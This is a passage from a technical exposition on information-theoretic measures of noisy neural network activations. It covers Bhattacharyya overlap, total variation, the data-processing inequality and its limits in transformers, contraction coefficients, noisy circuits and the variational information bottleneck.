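For TV, the best guess is whichever centre is nearer. It is right when the noise doesn't carry the activation past the midpoint, a distance of δ/2. The probability of this is Φ(δ/2σ), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than z. Setting this equal to (1 + TV)/2 gives

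TV = 2Φ(δ/2σ) − 1.

| Distance δ | BC | TV | Best guess is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1σ | 0.999 | 0.04 | 52% |
| 0.5σ | 0.97 | 0.20 | 60% |
| σ | 0.88 | 0.38 | 69% |
| 2σ | 0.61 | 0.68 | 84% |
| 3σ | 0.32 | 0.87 | 93% |
| 4σ | 0.14 | 0.95 | 98% |

A BC close to 1 can make two activations seem more alike than they are. When they are half a standard deviation apart, BC is 0.97, but the best guess about which one produced a noisy sample is right 60% of the time. For small distances, 1 − BC shrinks with the square of δ, while TV shrinks in proportion to δ.

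Small differences also accumulate across coordinates. Suppose two activations of GPT-2 small differ by 0.1σ in each of their 768 coordinates. An observer who sees only one coordinate can guess which activation it came from 52% of the time. The total distance between the activations is 0.1σ × √768, or about 2.8σ, so an observer who uses the whole vector is right about 92% of the time. By the product rule, the BC is 0.99875 to the power 768, or about 0.38.

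The noise may also differ from one direction to another. If it has standard deviation σᵢ in coordinate i, and the activations differ there by δᵢ, both formulas still hold once we replace δ/σ with

r = √(Σ (δᵢ/σᵢ)²),

which statisticians call the Mahalanobis distance. For example, let the noise have a standard deviation of 0.1 in the first coordinate and 10 in the second. Two activations that differ by 0.5 in the first coordinate have r = 5, a BC of 0.04 and a best guess that is right 99% of the time. Two that differ by 10 in the second have r = 1, a BC of 0.88 and a best guess that is right 69% of the time. The second pair is twenty times as far apart and still much harder to distinguish. Distance matters only relative to the noise in the same direction.

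The distributions of two noisy activations can differ even when their centres coincide. If earlier layers also add noise, later layers may stretch it by different amounts for different inputs. In one dimension, two Gaussians with the same centre and standard deviations of 1 and 3 have a BC of 0.77, because a value far from the centre probably came from the wider one. Nielsen gives a general formula for Gaussians with different centres and spreads, though the printed version leaves out the inverse of the covariance matrix in the exponent. Noise on the LayerNorm sphere isn't Gaussian, so calculating its overlap requires a separate formula.

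### What mutual information and similarity scores leave out

Unlike mutual information, the overlap of two noisy activations doesn't depend on how often their inputs occur. For two activations one standard deviation apart, the mutual information is 0.16 bit when the inputs are equally likely, but less than 0.001 bit when one input occurs only once in a thousand times. The Bhattacharyya coefficient (BC) is 0.88 in both cases.

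Mutual information is an average over inputs, so it can also be high when the network has completely merged two of them. Suppose there are 1,024 equally likely inputs, and the noisy activations separate all of them perfectly except for two, which share one distribution. The mutual information is 9.998 bits out of a possible 10, but no later layer can respond to those two inputs differently, even if one is a harmless request and the other a dangerous one.

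Point-based similarity scores leave out the noise. A common one is centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares two layers or two networks on the same set of inputs. For each representation, it computes the similarity of every pair of activations, using a dot product in the simplest (linear) version. The score is high if pairs that are similar in one representation are also similar in the other. Multiplying all the activations in one layer by 100 doesn't change linear CKA, because the relative similarities stay the same. But noise of a fixed size then hides far fewer of the differences between inputs.

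### Matrices of pairwise overlap

An N × N matrix of the BC for every pair in a sample of N inputs keeps the detail that a single average loses. *Comparing the information content of probabilistic representation spaces* (Murphy, Dillavou and Bassett, 2024) uses such matrices as "fingerprints" of noisy representations. Entry BCᵢⱼ is the overlap between the noisy activations for inputs i and j, so the diagonal entries are all 1. If the representation only sorts inputs into separate groups, the other entries are 1 within a group and 0 between groups. A value between 0 and 1 means that the representation partly distinguishes the two inputs.

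For three activations at 0, 1 and 5 on a line, with σ = 1, the matrix is

| | 0 | 1 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 1 | 0.88 | 0.04 |
| **1** | 0.88 | 1 | 0.14 |
| **5** | 0.04 | 0.14 | 1 |

The first two inputs are hard to tell apart, and the third is fairly distinct from both. The matrix also gives a lower bound on the mutual information when the N inputs are equally likely:

I(X;U) ≥ −(1/N) Σᵢ ln [(1/N) Σⱼ BCᵢⱼ],

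where U is the noisy activation. (The minus sign is missing from the formula as printed in the paper.) Each inner sum is the average overlap of one input with the whole sample, itself included. In the example, the bound is 0.59 nats, or 0.85 bit, out of a maximum of 1.58 bits. A perfect division into the same two groups would give 0.92 bit.

If two representations of the same inputs have independent noise, multiplying their matrices entry by entry gives the matrix for an observer who sees both. Murphy and colleagues use this to measure how much of their information two representations U and V share. Given the input, U and V are independent, so

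I(U;V) = I(X;U) + I(X;V) − I(X;U,V),

and the matrices give an estimate of each term on the right. The result is only an estimate, because subtracting one lower bound from others doesn't give a bound. To put it on a standard scale, the researchers divide I(U;V) by √(I(U;U′) · I(V;V′)), where U′ and V′ are second copies of the same representations with fresh noise. The usual version of this score divides by √(H(U)H(V)), but the entropy of a noisy variable includes the noise itself, so a representation would no longer score 1 when compared with itself.

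They tested the method on nine artificial representations of the same 64 data points, in which each point was a Gaussian in one or two dimensions. For each representation, they trained a classifier to identify the data point from a noisy sample. The pairs of points that the classifiers confused closely matched the pairs with high BCs, which suggests that the matrices reflect what a later network can use. Estimates from the matrices also agreed well with direct sampling and took about a hundredth of the time.

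Linear CKA did less well. Three of the representations arranged the points effectively along a single line, bent in different ways. The classifiers extracted similar information from all three, but linear CKA didn't give them high similarity scores. Two others split the points into the same kind of two groups but laid them out differently, and only the scores based on information or overlap reflected the resemblance. A version of CKA that used BCs instead of dot products captured both similarities, so the problem was the distances and dot products usually used in CKA, while the rest of the method worked well.

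In a larger test, Murphy and colleagues trained or collected sets of 50 variational autoencoders, networks that encode each image as a Gaussian distribution over a few numbers. They compared individual coordinates across each set, using 1,000 images for each fingerprint. In one set, trained on pictures of cars, seven combinations of information recurred across the networks. Three mixed the camera angle with features of the car, so a method that compared each coordinate with the dataset's labels would have missed the pattern.

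The matrices work well only when the noise makes the distributions of a fair number of inputs overlap. The estimated information can't exceed ln N, which is about 10 bits for 1,000 inputs. For complete codes of ten coordinates, the information was usually too large for this method, so the researchers used direct sampling instead. Most of the networks trained on the car dataset separated nearly all of its almost 18,000 images, so their complete codes carried the same information in a trivial sense, as those of two noiseless networks would. If every off-diagonal entry is close to zero, the matrix shows little more than that the noise is small compared with the distances between activations.

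### Reconstructing an input from noisy activations

An observer who doesn't have a short list of candidates may want to reconstruct the input itself. In *Guarantees of confidentiality via Hammersley-Chapman-Robbins bounds*, Chaudhuri, Guo and colleagues at Meta (2024) studied how far noise in the last activations before a classifier protects the privacy of the image that produced them. The Hammersley-Chapman-Robbins (HCR) bound, which dates from the early 1950s, limits how precise an unbiased estimate can be. An estimator is unbiased if its average over the noise equals the true value for every possible input.

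Let θ be the input and θ̂ₖ an unbiased estimate of its k-th number, such as the brightness of one pixel. Pick any change ε to the input, and let δ be the distance by which it moves the exact activation. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, the variance of the estimate is at least

εₖ² / (exp(δ²/σ²) − 1).

When the input changes by εₖ, the average estimate must change by the same amount. If the distributions of the two noisy activations overlap heavily, this requires an estimator that reacts strongly to small differences, and such an estimator also reacts strongly to the noise. For two Gaussians, the bound's denominator equals BC⁻⁸ − 1, so the bound is high when a large change to the input leaves the overlap almost complete.

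Suppose a change of 0.5 in a pixel's brightness, on a scale from 0 to 1, moves the activation by 0.1σ. Any unbiased estimate of the pixel's brightness then has a standard deviation of at least 5, which makes it useless. If the same change moves the activation by σ, the minimum standard deviation is 0.38. At 4σ, the minimum is less than 0.0002, so the bound from this particular change guarantees practically no protection.

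Every choice of ε gives a valid bound, but the bound is stronger when ε changes the image a lot and the activation very little. Chaudhuri and colleagues searched for such changes using the network's Jacobian, from 25 random starting points, and used ones that moved the activation by about σ/200 or less. A poor search weakens the guarantee but doesn't make it false. In the limit of tiny changes, the HCR bound becomes the better-known Cramér–Rao bound, which Hannun and colleagues had already applied to privacy in 2021.

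The results were weak, especially for the larger networks. On MNIST, which has images of handwritten digits, the noise reduced accuracy from 97.9% to 95.1%. The bound guaranteed noticeable errors in the reconstructed pixels, but nearly all the original pixels were close to black or white, so rounding would remove most of the errors. On CIFAR-10, which has small colour photographs in ten classes, the bound came close to ruling out a decent reconstruction. But accuracy fell from 70% to 50%, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that the noise caused little degradation.

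On ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, the guarantee was practically worthless. The bound allowed reconstructions that look identical to the originals, even though accuracy fell from 57% to 54% for the ResNet-18 network and from 64% to 54% for Swin-T. Chaudhuri and colleagues tested this by adding the smallest errors the bound allows to the original images. They didn't attack the networks, so their results don't show that anyone could recover the images. They suggest combining noise with shorter activation vectors, since both networks had more numbers in the activation than in the image.

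The HCR bound applies only to unbiased estimators, which also seriously limits its use for privacy. An attacker who knows what photographs usually look like can pull every estimate towards a typical image, which makes the estimates biased and can reduce their variance below the bound. An estimator that always returns the same grey picture, for example, has zero variance. TV gives a narrower guarantee that holds for any method of attack. An attacker choosing between two equally likely images can pick the right one with probability at most (1 + TV)/2.

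## The data-processing inequality and the conditions under which it binds

If two inputs produce heavily overlapping distributions at a noisy activation in a network, the layers after it can't make the inputs easier to tell apart. This is the data-processing inequality (DPI) applied to a pair of inputs. It holds only if all the information later layers receive about the input passes through that activation, and in a transformer some of it usually reaches them by other routes.

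### Why processing can't add information

Let X → Y → Z be a Markov chain, so that Z depends on X only through Y. By the chain rule, we can split the information that Y and Z together give about X in two ways:

I(X;Y,Z) = I(X;Y) + I(X;Z|Y) = I(X;Z) + I(X;Y|Z).

Here I(X;Z|Y) is the conditional mutual information, the average amount that Z reveals about X to someone who already knows Y. In a Markov chain it is zero. The other terms can't be negative, so

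I(X;Z) = I(X;Y) − I(X;Y|Z) ≤ I(X;Y).

The two sides are equal only if Y contains no further information about X once Z is known. For example, multiplying Y by 1,000 loses no information, because dividing by 1,000 recovers Y. The proof doesn't depend on how complicated the processing is, so the inequality still holds when the later layers are larger or better trained.

A similar proof works for two particular inputs. Let p and q be the distributions of the noisy activation for those inputs, and let k(z|y) be the probability that the later layers turn the value y into the output z. The output distributions are p′(z) = Σ k(z|y) p(y) and q′(z) = Σ k(z|y) q(y), with integrals in place of sums for continuous values. For every z, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

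√(p′(z) q′(z)) ≥ Σ k(z|y) √(p(y) q(y)).

Now add up both sides over all z. Since k(z|y) sums to 1 for each y, the right side becomes the Bhattacharyya coefficient (BC) of p and q. Hence

BC(p′, q′) ≥ BC(p, q).

Processing cannot lower the BC. In the earlier example with three outcomes, the distributions were (0.9, 0.1, 0) and (0.9, 0, 0.1), and the BC was 0.9. If a later layer merges the first two outcomes, the probabilities become (1, 0) and (0.9, 0.1), and the BC rises to 0.95. If it merges the last two instead, the distributions become identical.

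The same inequality holds for a whole family of measures called f-divergences:

D_f(P‖Q) = Σ q(y) f(p(y)/q(y)),

where f is any convex function with f(1) = 0. Choosing f(t) = t log t gives the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, ½|t − 1| gives total variation (TV), and 1 − √t gives 1 − BC, the squared Hellinger distance. After processing, the ratio p′(z)/q′(z) is a weighted average of the ratios p(y)/q(y) for the values of y that can lead to z. A convex function of an average is never more than the average of the function, so no f-divergence can increase. Murphy relies on the squared Hellinger version, which dates from work by Ali and Silvey and by Csiszár in the 1960s. The ordinary distance between two activations isn't an f-divergence, which is why a layer can magnify it.

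### From overlap to behaviour

To use the theorem for interpreting a network, we need three premises:

- The noise is working noise, so later layers receive only noisy values.
- Everything downstream gets its information about the input through the noisy activation in question.
- The distributions of that activation for the two inputs overlap heavily.

It then follows that the distributions of anything computed downstream overlap at least as heavily, whatever the later weights are.

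Measurement noise doesn't meet the first premise, because later layers still receive the exact value. Working noise must also be unpredictable to the later layers. If a network reads an exact activation u once as u + N and again as 2u + N, with the same random draw N, subtracting the first read from the second gives u exactly. Murphy avoids this by drawing independent noise at every read. Noise present only during training gives no guarantee for the finished network.

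The overlap also has to be very close to 1 to guarantee similar outputs. A BC of 0.99 still allows a TV of 0.14, so the average probability of a particular next word could differ by 14 percentage points between the two inputs. To guarantee a difference of at most one point from the BC alone, we need a BC of at least 0.99995.

A better guarantee is available for outputs that are rare for one of the inputs. Suppose a certain output has probability a for the first input and b for the second. Checking whether the output occurs is a form of processing, so the DPI gives

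√(ab) + √((1 − a)(1 − b)) ≥ BC.

If a is zero, b can be at most 1 − BC². With a BC of 0.99, an output that never occurs for one input can occur at most 2% of the time for the other, which may still be too often if the output is dangerous.

In a network with several noisy layers, the relevant overlap is between the complete distributions, which include the effects of all earlier noise. These distributions are often hard to calculate. It is easier to fix one draw of the earlier noise, use it for both inputs, calculate the BC, and average the result over many draws. The average is the BC for an observer who also knows the earlier noise. Discarding that knowledge is a form of processing, so the true BC must be at least as high. Murphy uses this average as a lower bound, which is safe for this argument because a high average guarantees a high overlap.

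### Skip connections and attention

The second premise, that the noisy activation is the only route, is the hardest to meet. A plain layered network with noise after every layer meets it, since each activation is the only input to the next layer. In Murphy's noisy transformers, though, each block receives a noisy copy of the residual stream while the stream itself stays exact. If u is the stream, v is the noisy read and g is the function the block computes, the stream after the block is

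u + g(v).

For an MLP block, which handles each position separately, the overlap between two reads limits how different the updates g(v) can be. The new streams can still differ by more than this, because u bypasses the noise. A later block with a less noisy read can therefore easily separate two inputs that this block could barely distinguish.

The DPI therefore applies to a cut, a set of places through which every path from input to output must pass. The network computes everything after the cut from the noisy values there, so the joint distribution of those values limits all later processing. In a plain noisy network, every layer is a cut. In Murphy's transformers, the final read at a position is a cut for the prediction there, because the model computes the next-token scores from this read alone. A single read in the middle of the network isn't a cut, however noisy it is.

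Attention adds routes between positions. An attention block's output at one position depends on the reads at every position it can attend to, so only the joint distribution of those reads limits the output, as Murphy points out. Suppose two prompts differ only in their second word. At the fifth word, the streams may overlap almost completely in an early layer, but the attention block there can bring in information from the second word, where the prompts are usually easy to tell apart. High overlap at the fifth word therefore gives no guarantee about what the block will add there.

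Small differences can also add up across positions. If 100 positions each have a BC of 0.99 and their noise is independent, their joint BC is 0.99^100, or about 0.37. This product rule fails if the noise is correlated, as it can be after attention spreads earlier noise from one position to others. Suppose one position contains S + N and another contains only N, where S is the signal and N is the noise. The second position reveals nothing about the signal by itself, so the product rule would give the BC of the first position. But subtracting the second position from the first recovers the signal exactly.

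### Repeated reads of one stream

The same stream also gets many reads. Murphy's versions of GPT-2 small and ViT-S have 25 per position, two in each of the 12 layers and one at the end. If each is a look at the same unchanged pair of activations, with independent noise, the BCs multiply. With a BC of 0.9 per read, the joint BC is

0.9²⁵ ≈ 0.07.

With Gaussian noise, an ideal observer could guess the input correctly about 68% of the time from one read and about 99% of the time from all 25. Inputs that are hard to tell apart at each read can therefore be easy for the whole network to distinguish.

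In a real network, the blocks add to the stream between reads. But the joint BC depends on how the two inputs compare when all earlier noisy reads have come out the same. Since the blocks calculate their updates from those reads, they add the same vectors for both inputs, and the exact streams still differ by the original amount. LayerNorm can change the size of this difference at the next read. If the updates make the streams three times as long, the difference is about a third as large after normalization, and the overlap rises. For any sequence of reads, the joint BC is at least the product of each read's lowest possible BC across all results of the earlier reads.

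A network can exploit repeated reads by having each block write its noisy evidence into a spare direction of the stream. The final read can then use the accumulated evidence, and may separate the inputs much better than any earlier read.

### Generated text that re-enters as input

A language model chooses a token, adds it to the text and runs again. Sampling a token is processing, so the data-processing inequality applies to it, but the limit on the information in a whole answer depends on how often the model reprocesses the prompt.

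Suppose a network encodes a prompt once as a noisy vector and then writes its answer from that vector alone. For any two prompts, the total variation distance between the distributions of complete answers can't exceed the distance between the distributions of the vectors, no matter how long the answers are.

If the network instead rereads the exact prompt with new noise for every token, each token provides another chance to tell the prompts apart. Suppose that, for any text generated so far, the TV between the two distributions of the next token is at most η. For an answer of n tokens, the TV is then at most

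1 − (1 − η)ⁿ.

This holds because two answers that have matched so far can be made to match at the next token with probability at least 1 − η. *Strong data-processing inequalities for channels and Bayesian networks* proves the same kind of bound for a noisy channel with feedback, where each new message can depend on everything received so far. With η = 0.01, the limit is 0.10 after 10 tokens, 0.63 after 100 and 0.99 after 500, so two prompts that are almost impossible to distinguish from the next token alone can still lead to clearly different long answers.

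Most implementations do something in between, storing the keys and values of earlier positions and reusing them for later tokens. In a noisy transformer, the stored keys and values contain noise that the network drew only once, so rereading them doesn't average the noise away. Together with the final read that produced the first new token, the stored keys and values form a cut between the prompt and the whole answer. This cut is valid for an answer of any length, but it is large. In GPT-2 small, it includes 12 noisy attention reads for every position in the prompt, so its joint overlap can be very low even if each read has a high overlap.

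Generated tokens are fed back into the model without noise. If two runs choose different tokens early on, all later passes receive different text, and the answers may soon have little in common. This affects how much the answers differ when they do differ, but it can't raise the TV above the limit, which already applies to the complete sequence.

### Why low overlap proves less than high overlap

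High overlap at a cut forces the rest of the network to treat two inputs alike, but low overlap doesn't force it to treat them differently, because a later layer can still ignore the difference, for instance by multiplying it by zero. Murphy calls the method "deliberately one-sided" for this reason. Low overlap shows that a distinction is available, but not what the distinction is or whether the next block uses it. The next block may be unable to extract it, because the ideal observer, unlike the block, has no limit on the computations it can perform.

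We can also use the output to bound the overlap at earlier cuts. Suppose a model answers "yes" 90% of the time for one input and 10% of the time for another. These output distributions have a BC of 0.6, so the distributions at every cut between the inputs and the output must have a BC of at most 0.6. Similar outputs don't show that the distributions at earlier cuts overlap, because the network may have separated the inputs clearly and then discarded the difference just before the output.

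Comparing successive cuts can show where a distinction was lost. If the BC is 0.1 at one cut and 0.95 at the next, the layers between them discarded most of the distinction, and nothing after the second cut can restore it. Successive reads of an exact residual stream don't support this conclusion, because a distinction barely visible at one read can reappear at the next.

### How quickly information fades with depth

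The DPI guarantees that information doesn't increase, but not that it decreases. A stronger result needs a measure of how much each noisy layer must lose. The Dobrushin contraction coefficient of a channel K is the largest possible ratio of the TV between its output distributions to the TV between its input distributions. Dobrushin showed in 1956 that it's enough to compare fixed inputs:

η_TV = max TV(K(·|x), K(·|x′)) over all pairs of inputs x and x′.

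This holds because we can draw one input from each of the two input distributions so that the inputs are equal with probability 1 − TV. If the inputs are equal, we can give them the same output. If they differ, we can still make their outputs agree with probability at least 1 − η_TV. The outputs therefore differ with probability at most η_TV times the original TV. After L layers with the same coefficient, the TV is at most η_TV^L.

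A strong data-processing inequality gives a similar limit for mutual information:

I(X;Z) ≤ η · I(X;Y), with η less than 1.

The coefficient η depends on the channel from Y to Z but not on the distribution of the inputs. *Strong data-processing inequalities for channels and Bayesian networks* reports that η_TV is always a valid choice for η, and that the channel reduces every f-divergence to at most η_TV times its original value. Often a smaller coefficient is also valid. For a channel that flips a bit with probability δ, η_TV is |1 − 2δ|, but the smallest valid coefficient for mutual information is (1 − 2δ)². With 10% flips, these are 0.8 and 0.64.

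In Xie's example of a bit passing through two such channels, the information fell from 0.53 bit to 0.32 bit, so the second channel preserved about 60%, within the limit of 64%. A still tighter bound takes into account how much information comes in. The F_I curve gives the most information that the output can carry when the input carries at most t. For this channel, the curve gives exactly 0.32 bit at t = 0.53, so the second channel loses as little information as possible.

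Suppose we add Gaussian noise with σ = 1 to each unit's output in a network with one unit per layer and outputs between −1 and 1. The two most distinguishable outputs are −1 and 1, which are two standard deviations apart, so the coefficient is 0.68. After ten layers, at most about 2% of the original TV remains. Whatever the two inputs are, an ideal observer of the last activation can guess between them correctly at most about 51% of the time.

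Widening the layers removes nearly all of this effect. With d units per layer, two activations can be as far apart as 2√d, and the coefficient is

η_TV = 2Φ(√d) − 1,

by the earlier formula for the TV of two Gaussians, which Polyanskiy and Wu (2014), in *Dissipation of information in channels with input constraints*, apply in the same way. For 100 units, the coefficient falls short of 1 by about 1.5 × 10⁻²³. The bound would need about 4.5 × 10²² layers to fall to one half, so it gives no useful limit for any real network.

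A wide network can actually preserve a bit this well, so this isn't just a weakness of the bound. The network can represent the bit as +1 or −1 in all 100 units and have the next layer take the sign of their sum, which gives an error probability of less than 10⁻²³ per layer. The capacity formula still limits each noisy layer of 100 units to 50 bits in total, but wide layers can pass the same few bits along almost indefinitely.

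A particular network may not use the full range available. If no two of its activations are more than one noise standard deviation apart, its coefficient is at most 0.38 for any width. LayerNorm doesn't reduce the available range much, because opposite points on its sphere are also 2√d apart. With the 768 coordinates of GPT-2 small, σ would have to be about 28 to bring this distance down to two standard deviations, while a normalized coordinate has a typical size of 1.

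### When only the average size is limited

The calculation above requires a hard limit on every activation, such as the one imposed by tanh or a normalization step. If only the average squared size is limited, the contraction coefficient is 1 even for a single unit. Suppose a unit outputs 0 in 96% of cases and, in the other 4%, outputs 5 for one message and −5 for the other. Its average squared output is 1, and the TV between the two distributions before the noise is 0.04. Gaussian noise with σ = 1 removes less than a millionth of that TV. Making the nonzero outputs rarer and larger, while keeping the average squared output at 1, brings the share of TV that survives the noise as close to 1 as we like.

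But this method protects only small differences. A TV near 1 would require large outputs most of the time, and the limit on the average rules that out. Polyanskiy and Wu therefore replaced the single coefficient with what they call a Dobrushin curve, which gives the largest possible output TV for each input TV. They used it to study a chain of n noisy channels, with an arbitrary processing step before each one and a limit on the average squared signal. The information about the original message still goes to zero, but the bound falls only in proportion to

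log log n / log n.

When the message is a single Gaussian number, suitable processing steps achieve this rate, so the bound has the right form. Increasing the number of steps from a thousand to a million reduces this expression by only about a third. If every signal has a hard limit, the decay is at least exponential. In a related control problem, even the best linear controller kept only an exponentially small correlation with the original signal, so the slow decay there required nonlinear steps.

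Polyanskiy and Wu first proved their result for TV and then converted it to mutual information. *Strong Data Processing Inequalities for Input Constrained Additive Noise Channels* (2015) instead bounds the F_I curve directly. In a neural network, a hard limit on each activation can guarantee that a fixed share of the information disappears at every layer, but a penalty on large activations can't, because it restrains only their average size.

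### Circuits of unreliable parts

Long before deep learning, von Neumann considered a similar problem in circuits where each gate computes one bit but sometimes outputs the wrong value, independently of the other gates. Evans and Schulman (1999), in *Signal propagation and noisy circuits*, worked out how much noise such circuits can tolerate and how much deeper the noise forces them to be. Sun (2025), in *Noise Quantification and Control in Circuits via Strong Data-Processing Inequalities*, gives full proofs, which also cover gates that turn 0 into 1 more often than 1 into 0.

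For one noisy gate, the share of information that gets through is at most

c = 1 − BC²,

where BC is the overlap between the outputs for a correct value of 0 and a correct value of 1. (The papers write this in terms of the two error probabilities.) If the gate errs 10% of the time in either direction, the BC is 0.6 and c is 0.64.

A path through m gates preserves at most a share cᵐ, but a circuit may contain many paths. Evans and Schulman showed that the information from one input bit is at most the sum of these shares over all the paths from it. If each gate takes k inputs and the circuit has depth d, the sum over all paths from all inputs is at most (ck)ᵈ when ck is greater than 1. A circuit that reliably computes a function of n bits has to be able to pass on information about every one of them, which requires

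nΔ ≤ (ck)ᵈ.

Here Δ = 1 − h(δ), where δ is the allowed probability of a wrong answer and h(δ) is the entropy in bits of a coin that lands heads with probability δ.

If ck is at most 1, the number of paths doesn't grow fast enough to make up for the loss along each one. Δ is then at most 1/n, so reliable computation becomes impossible as n grows. For gates with equal error rates in both directions, avoiding this requires an error rate below (1 − 1/√k)/2, which is 14.6% for two inputs and 21.1% for three. Below this threshold, the circuit may still have to be deeper than a perfect one. With two-input gates and functions of very many bits, the minimum depth is about 1.06 times the noiseless minimum at a 1% error rate and about 2.8 times at a 10% error rate.

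Von Neumann's remedy was to build three copies of a circuit and take a majority vote. If each copy is wrong 10% of the time and the voting gate itself fails 1% of the time, the result is wrong only 3.7% of the time. Sun shows that voting among three copies can reduce errors only if the voting gate fails less than 1/6 (about 16.7%) of the time. This is stricter than Evans and Schulman's 21.1% bound, which is necessary but not sufficient for a reliable circuit to exist.

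Neurons usually take far more inputs than logic gates. For k = 768 inputs, the threshold is an error rate of 48%, barely better than a coin flip, so the theorem rules out very little for networks of ordinary width.

### Networks of noisy binary neurons

Zhou, Zhuang and colleagues (2021), in *Information contraction in noisy binary neural networks and its implications*, extended these results to whole layers. Their neurons output 0 or 1 according to a weighted sum of their inputs, then flip the result with probability ξ. For any channel with finitely many inputs and outputs, they proved that the share of information passed is at most 1 − BC², where BC is now the smallest overlap between the output distributions of any two inputs. For a layer of n independent neurons, this gives

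1 − (4ξ − 4ξ²)ⁿ.

With 10% flips, the limit is 0.64 for a layer of one neuron, 0.953 for three and 0.99996 for ten. The limits for successive layers multiply, so ten layers preserve at most about 1% of the information if they have one neuron each, and at most 62% if they have three. Evans and Schulman's path sum would give 1.92 for a single layer of three neurons, which sets no limit because it is above 1.

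Noise therefore favours short, wide networks, whereas many results on noiseless networks favour deep ones because they can compute some functions with fewer neurons. Zhou and colleagues combined the two requirements for parity, which reports whether the number of ones in the input is odd. For 500 million inputs, neurons that flip 37% of the time and an allowed error rate of 40%, the lower bound on the number of neurons was smallest at four layers, at about 61. Without noise, the lower bound for networks of up to six layers was about 7. They caution that the true optimum may differ because the bounds aren't tight, and they don't construct a network of either size.

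They also applied the theorem to a memory that stores one bit in n unreliable cells and corrects errors at regular intervals. Their upper limit on how long the bit can survive grows exponentially with n. Repeating the bit and taking a majority vote achieves a survival time that also grows exponentially, with an exponent half as large. This exponential growth is another sign that width protects information from noise.

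These theorems concern binary neurons, and Zhou and colleagues leave continuous activations to future work. Zhou and colleagues also assume that connections run only between adjacent layers, which excludes the residual stream.

*Strong data-processing inequalities for channels and Bayesian networks* covers networks with skip connections, as long as they have no loops. If each noisy node is deleted independently with probability 1 − η, where η is that node's contraction coefficient, then the contraction coefficient from the input to the output is at most the probability that at least one complete path survives. For two parallel channels, each with η = 0.9, this bound is 0.99, while the path sum gives 1.8.

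An exact residual stream has η = 1, so it never disappears. In Murphy's transformers, the path along the stream always survives as far as the final read, so the bound on the prediction is the coefficient of that read, and noise in the other 24 reads doesn't lower it. In a post-norm transformer, however, the whole stream passes through a normalization step after each addition. If those steps are noisy, the streams at all positions together form a cut at every layer, so the coefficients of successive layers multiply. Even then, each coefficient is very close to 1 unless the noise is large compared with the full width of the stream.

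## Bottlenecks that charge a network for information

Noise limits how much information a layer can pass, but the network may still fill that capacity with details its task doesn't need. An information bottleneck discourages this with a training objective that rewards accurate predictions and penalizes the information that passes through a noisy channel. Researchers use such penalties to score image regions, attention heads and input variables.

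### Keeping what predicts the target

Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, defined the relevant information in a signal X as what X reveals about another variable Y. For a photograph of a face, Y might be the person's name. They looked for a code Z, computed from X, that is short but keeps as much information about Y as possible. In the form most common today, the aim is to maximize

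I(Y;Z) − β · I(X;Z),

where β is the price of information.

Suppose X is a card drawn from a full deck and Y is its colour. A code that names the card carries 5.7 bits about the card and 1 bit about its colour, so it scores 1 − 5.7β. A code that gives only the colour scores 1 − β, which is higher for any positive β. Once β reaches 1, no code can score above zero because, by the data-processing inequality (DPI), I(Y;Z) can't exceed I(X;Z). Goldfeld and Polyanskiy multiply I(Y;Z) by β instead, so in their formula a larger β means less compression.

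They also point out that Witsenhausen and Wyner posed essentially the same problem in 1975, and that it relaxes an older idea from statistics, the minimal sufficient statistic, which is a summary of X that keeps everything X reveals about Y and can be computed from any other summary that does so. The colour of the card is an example. According to *On the Information Bottleneck Problems* (2020), the choice of mutual information was at first based on intuition, and researchers only later connected it to a standard problem in data compression.

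Tishby and colleagues gave equations that you can solve by repeated substitution if X and Y take finitely many values and their joint distribution is known. A solution also exists for Gaussian variables, but neither method works for photographs.

### A bound that a network can train on

In *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck*, Alemi, Fischer and colleagues (2016) replaced both terms of the information bottleneck objective with quantities that a network can estimate from samples. An encoder network takes the input x and computes the mean μ and standard deviation σ of a Gaussian for each coordinate of the code z. The network samples z from these Gaussians, and a decoder q(y|z) predicts the label y from z alone, so the noise is part of the computation that produces the prediction.

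For the label, I(Y;Z) = H(Y) − H(Y|Z), where H(Y) is fixed by the data. The decoder's average value of −ln q(y|z) is the ordinary cross-entropy loss of a classifier, and it is never less than H(Y|Z). Reducing it therefore raises a lower bound on I(Y;Z). Chalk, Marre and Tkacik (2016) independently arrived at the same approach in *Relevant sparse codes with variational information bottleneck*.

The cost term is harder. The mutual information I(X;Z) is the average of D(p(z|x)‖p(z)), where p(z) is the distribution of codes over all inputs, and computing p(z) means averaging over every possible input. Alemi and colleagues put a fixed distribution r(z), called the prior, in its place. Since

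ln [p(z|x)/r(z)] = ln [p(z|x)/p(z)] + ln [p(z)/r(z)],

averaging over inputs and codes gives

E[D(p(z|x)‖r(z))] = I(X;Z) + D(p(z)‖r(z)).

The last term can't be negative, so the left side is an upper bound on the information. The network trains on the cross-entropy plus β times this bound. If r is a standard Gaussian, the charge for each coordinate is

½ (μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²) nats.

A coordinate with μ = 0 and σ = 1 for every input costs nothing and carries nothing.

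The bound is exact when the codes, pooled over all inputs, follow the prior. For example, let x and the prior both be standard normal, and let the code be √(1 − σ²) · x plus independent Gaussian noise of variance σ². The codes then follow the prior, and the average KL divergence from the prior equals the mutual information between x and its code, ½ ln(1/σ²).

When the overall distribution of codes differs from the prior, the charge exceeds the information the codes reveal. For two equally likely inputs with means at −1 and 1 and σ = 0.3, the code reveals almost exactly 0.69 nat, but the charge is 1.25 nats because the codes form two narrow peaks while the prior has one broad peak. Repetition also widens the gap. If two coordinates carry the same Gaussian number with independent noise of variance 0.1, the total charge is 2.30 nats, but the pair reveals only 1.47. Training tends to shrink these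 gaps because they are part of the loss. *InfoCons* (2025), which explains classifiers of 3D point clouds, makes the prior learnable, which can shrink them further.

The KL divergence of an input's code distribution from the prior also limits how distinguishable the input is. By Pinsker's inequality, the total variation (TV) between two distributions is at most √(D/2), where D is the KL divergence between them in nats. If two inputs each have a divergence of 0.01 nat from the prior, each code distribution is within about 0.07 of the prior in TV, so the TV between them is at most about 0.14. A large divergence from the prior does not guarantee that two inputs are distinguishable, because both can share one distribution far from the prior.

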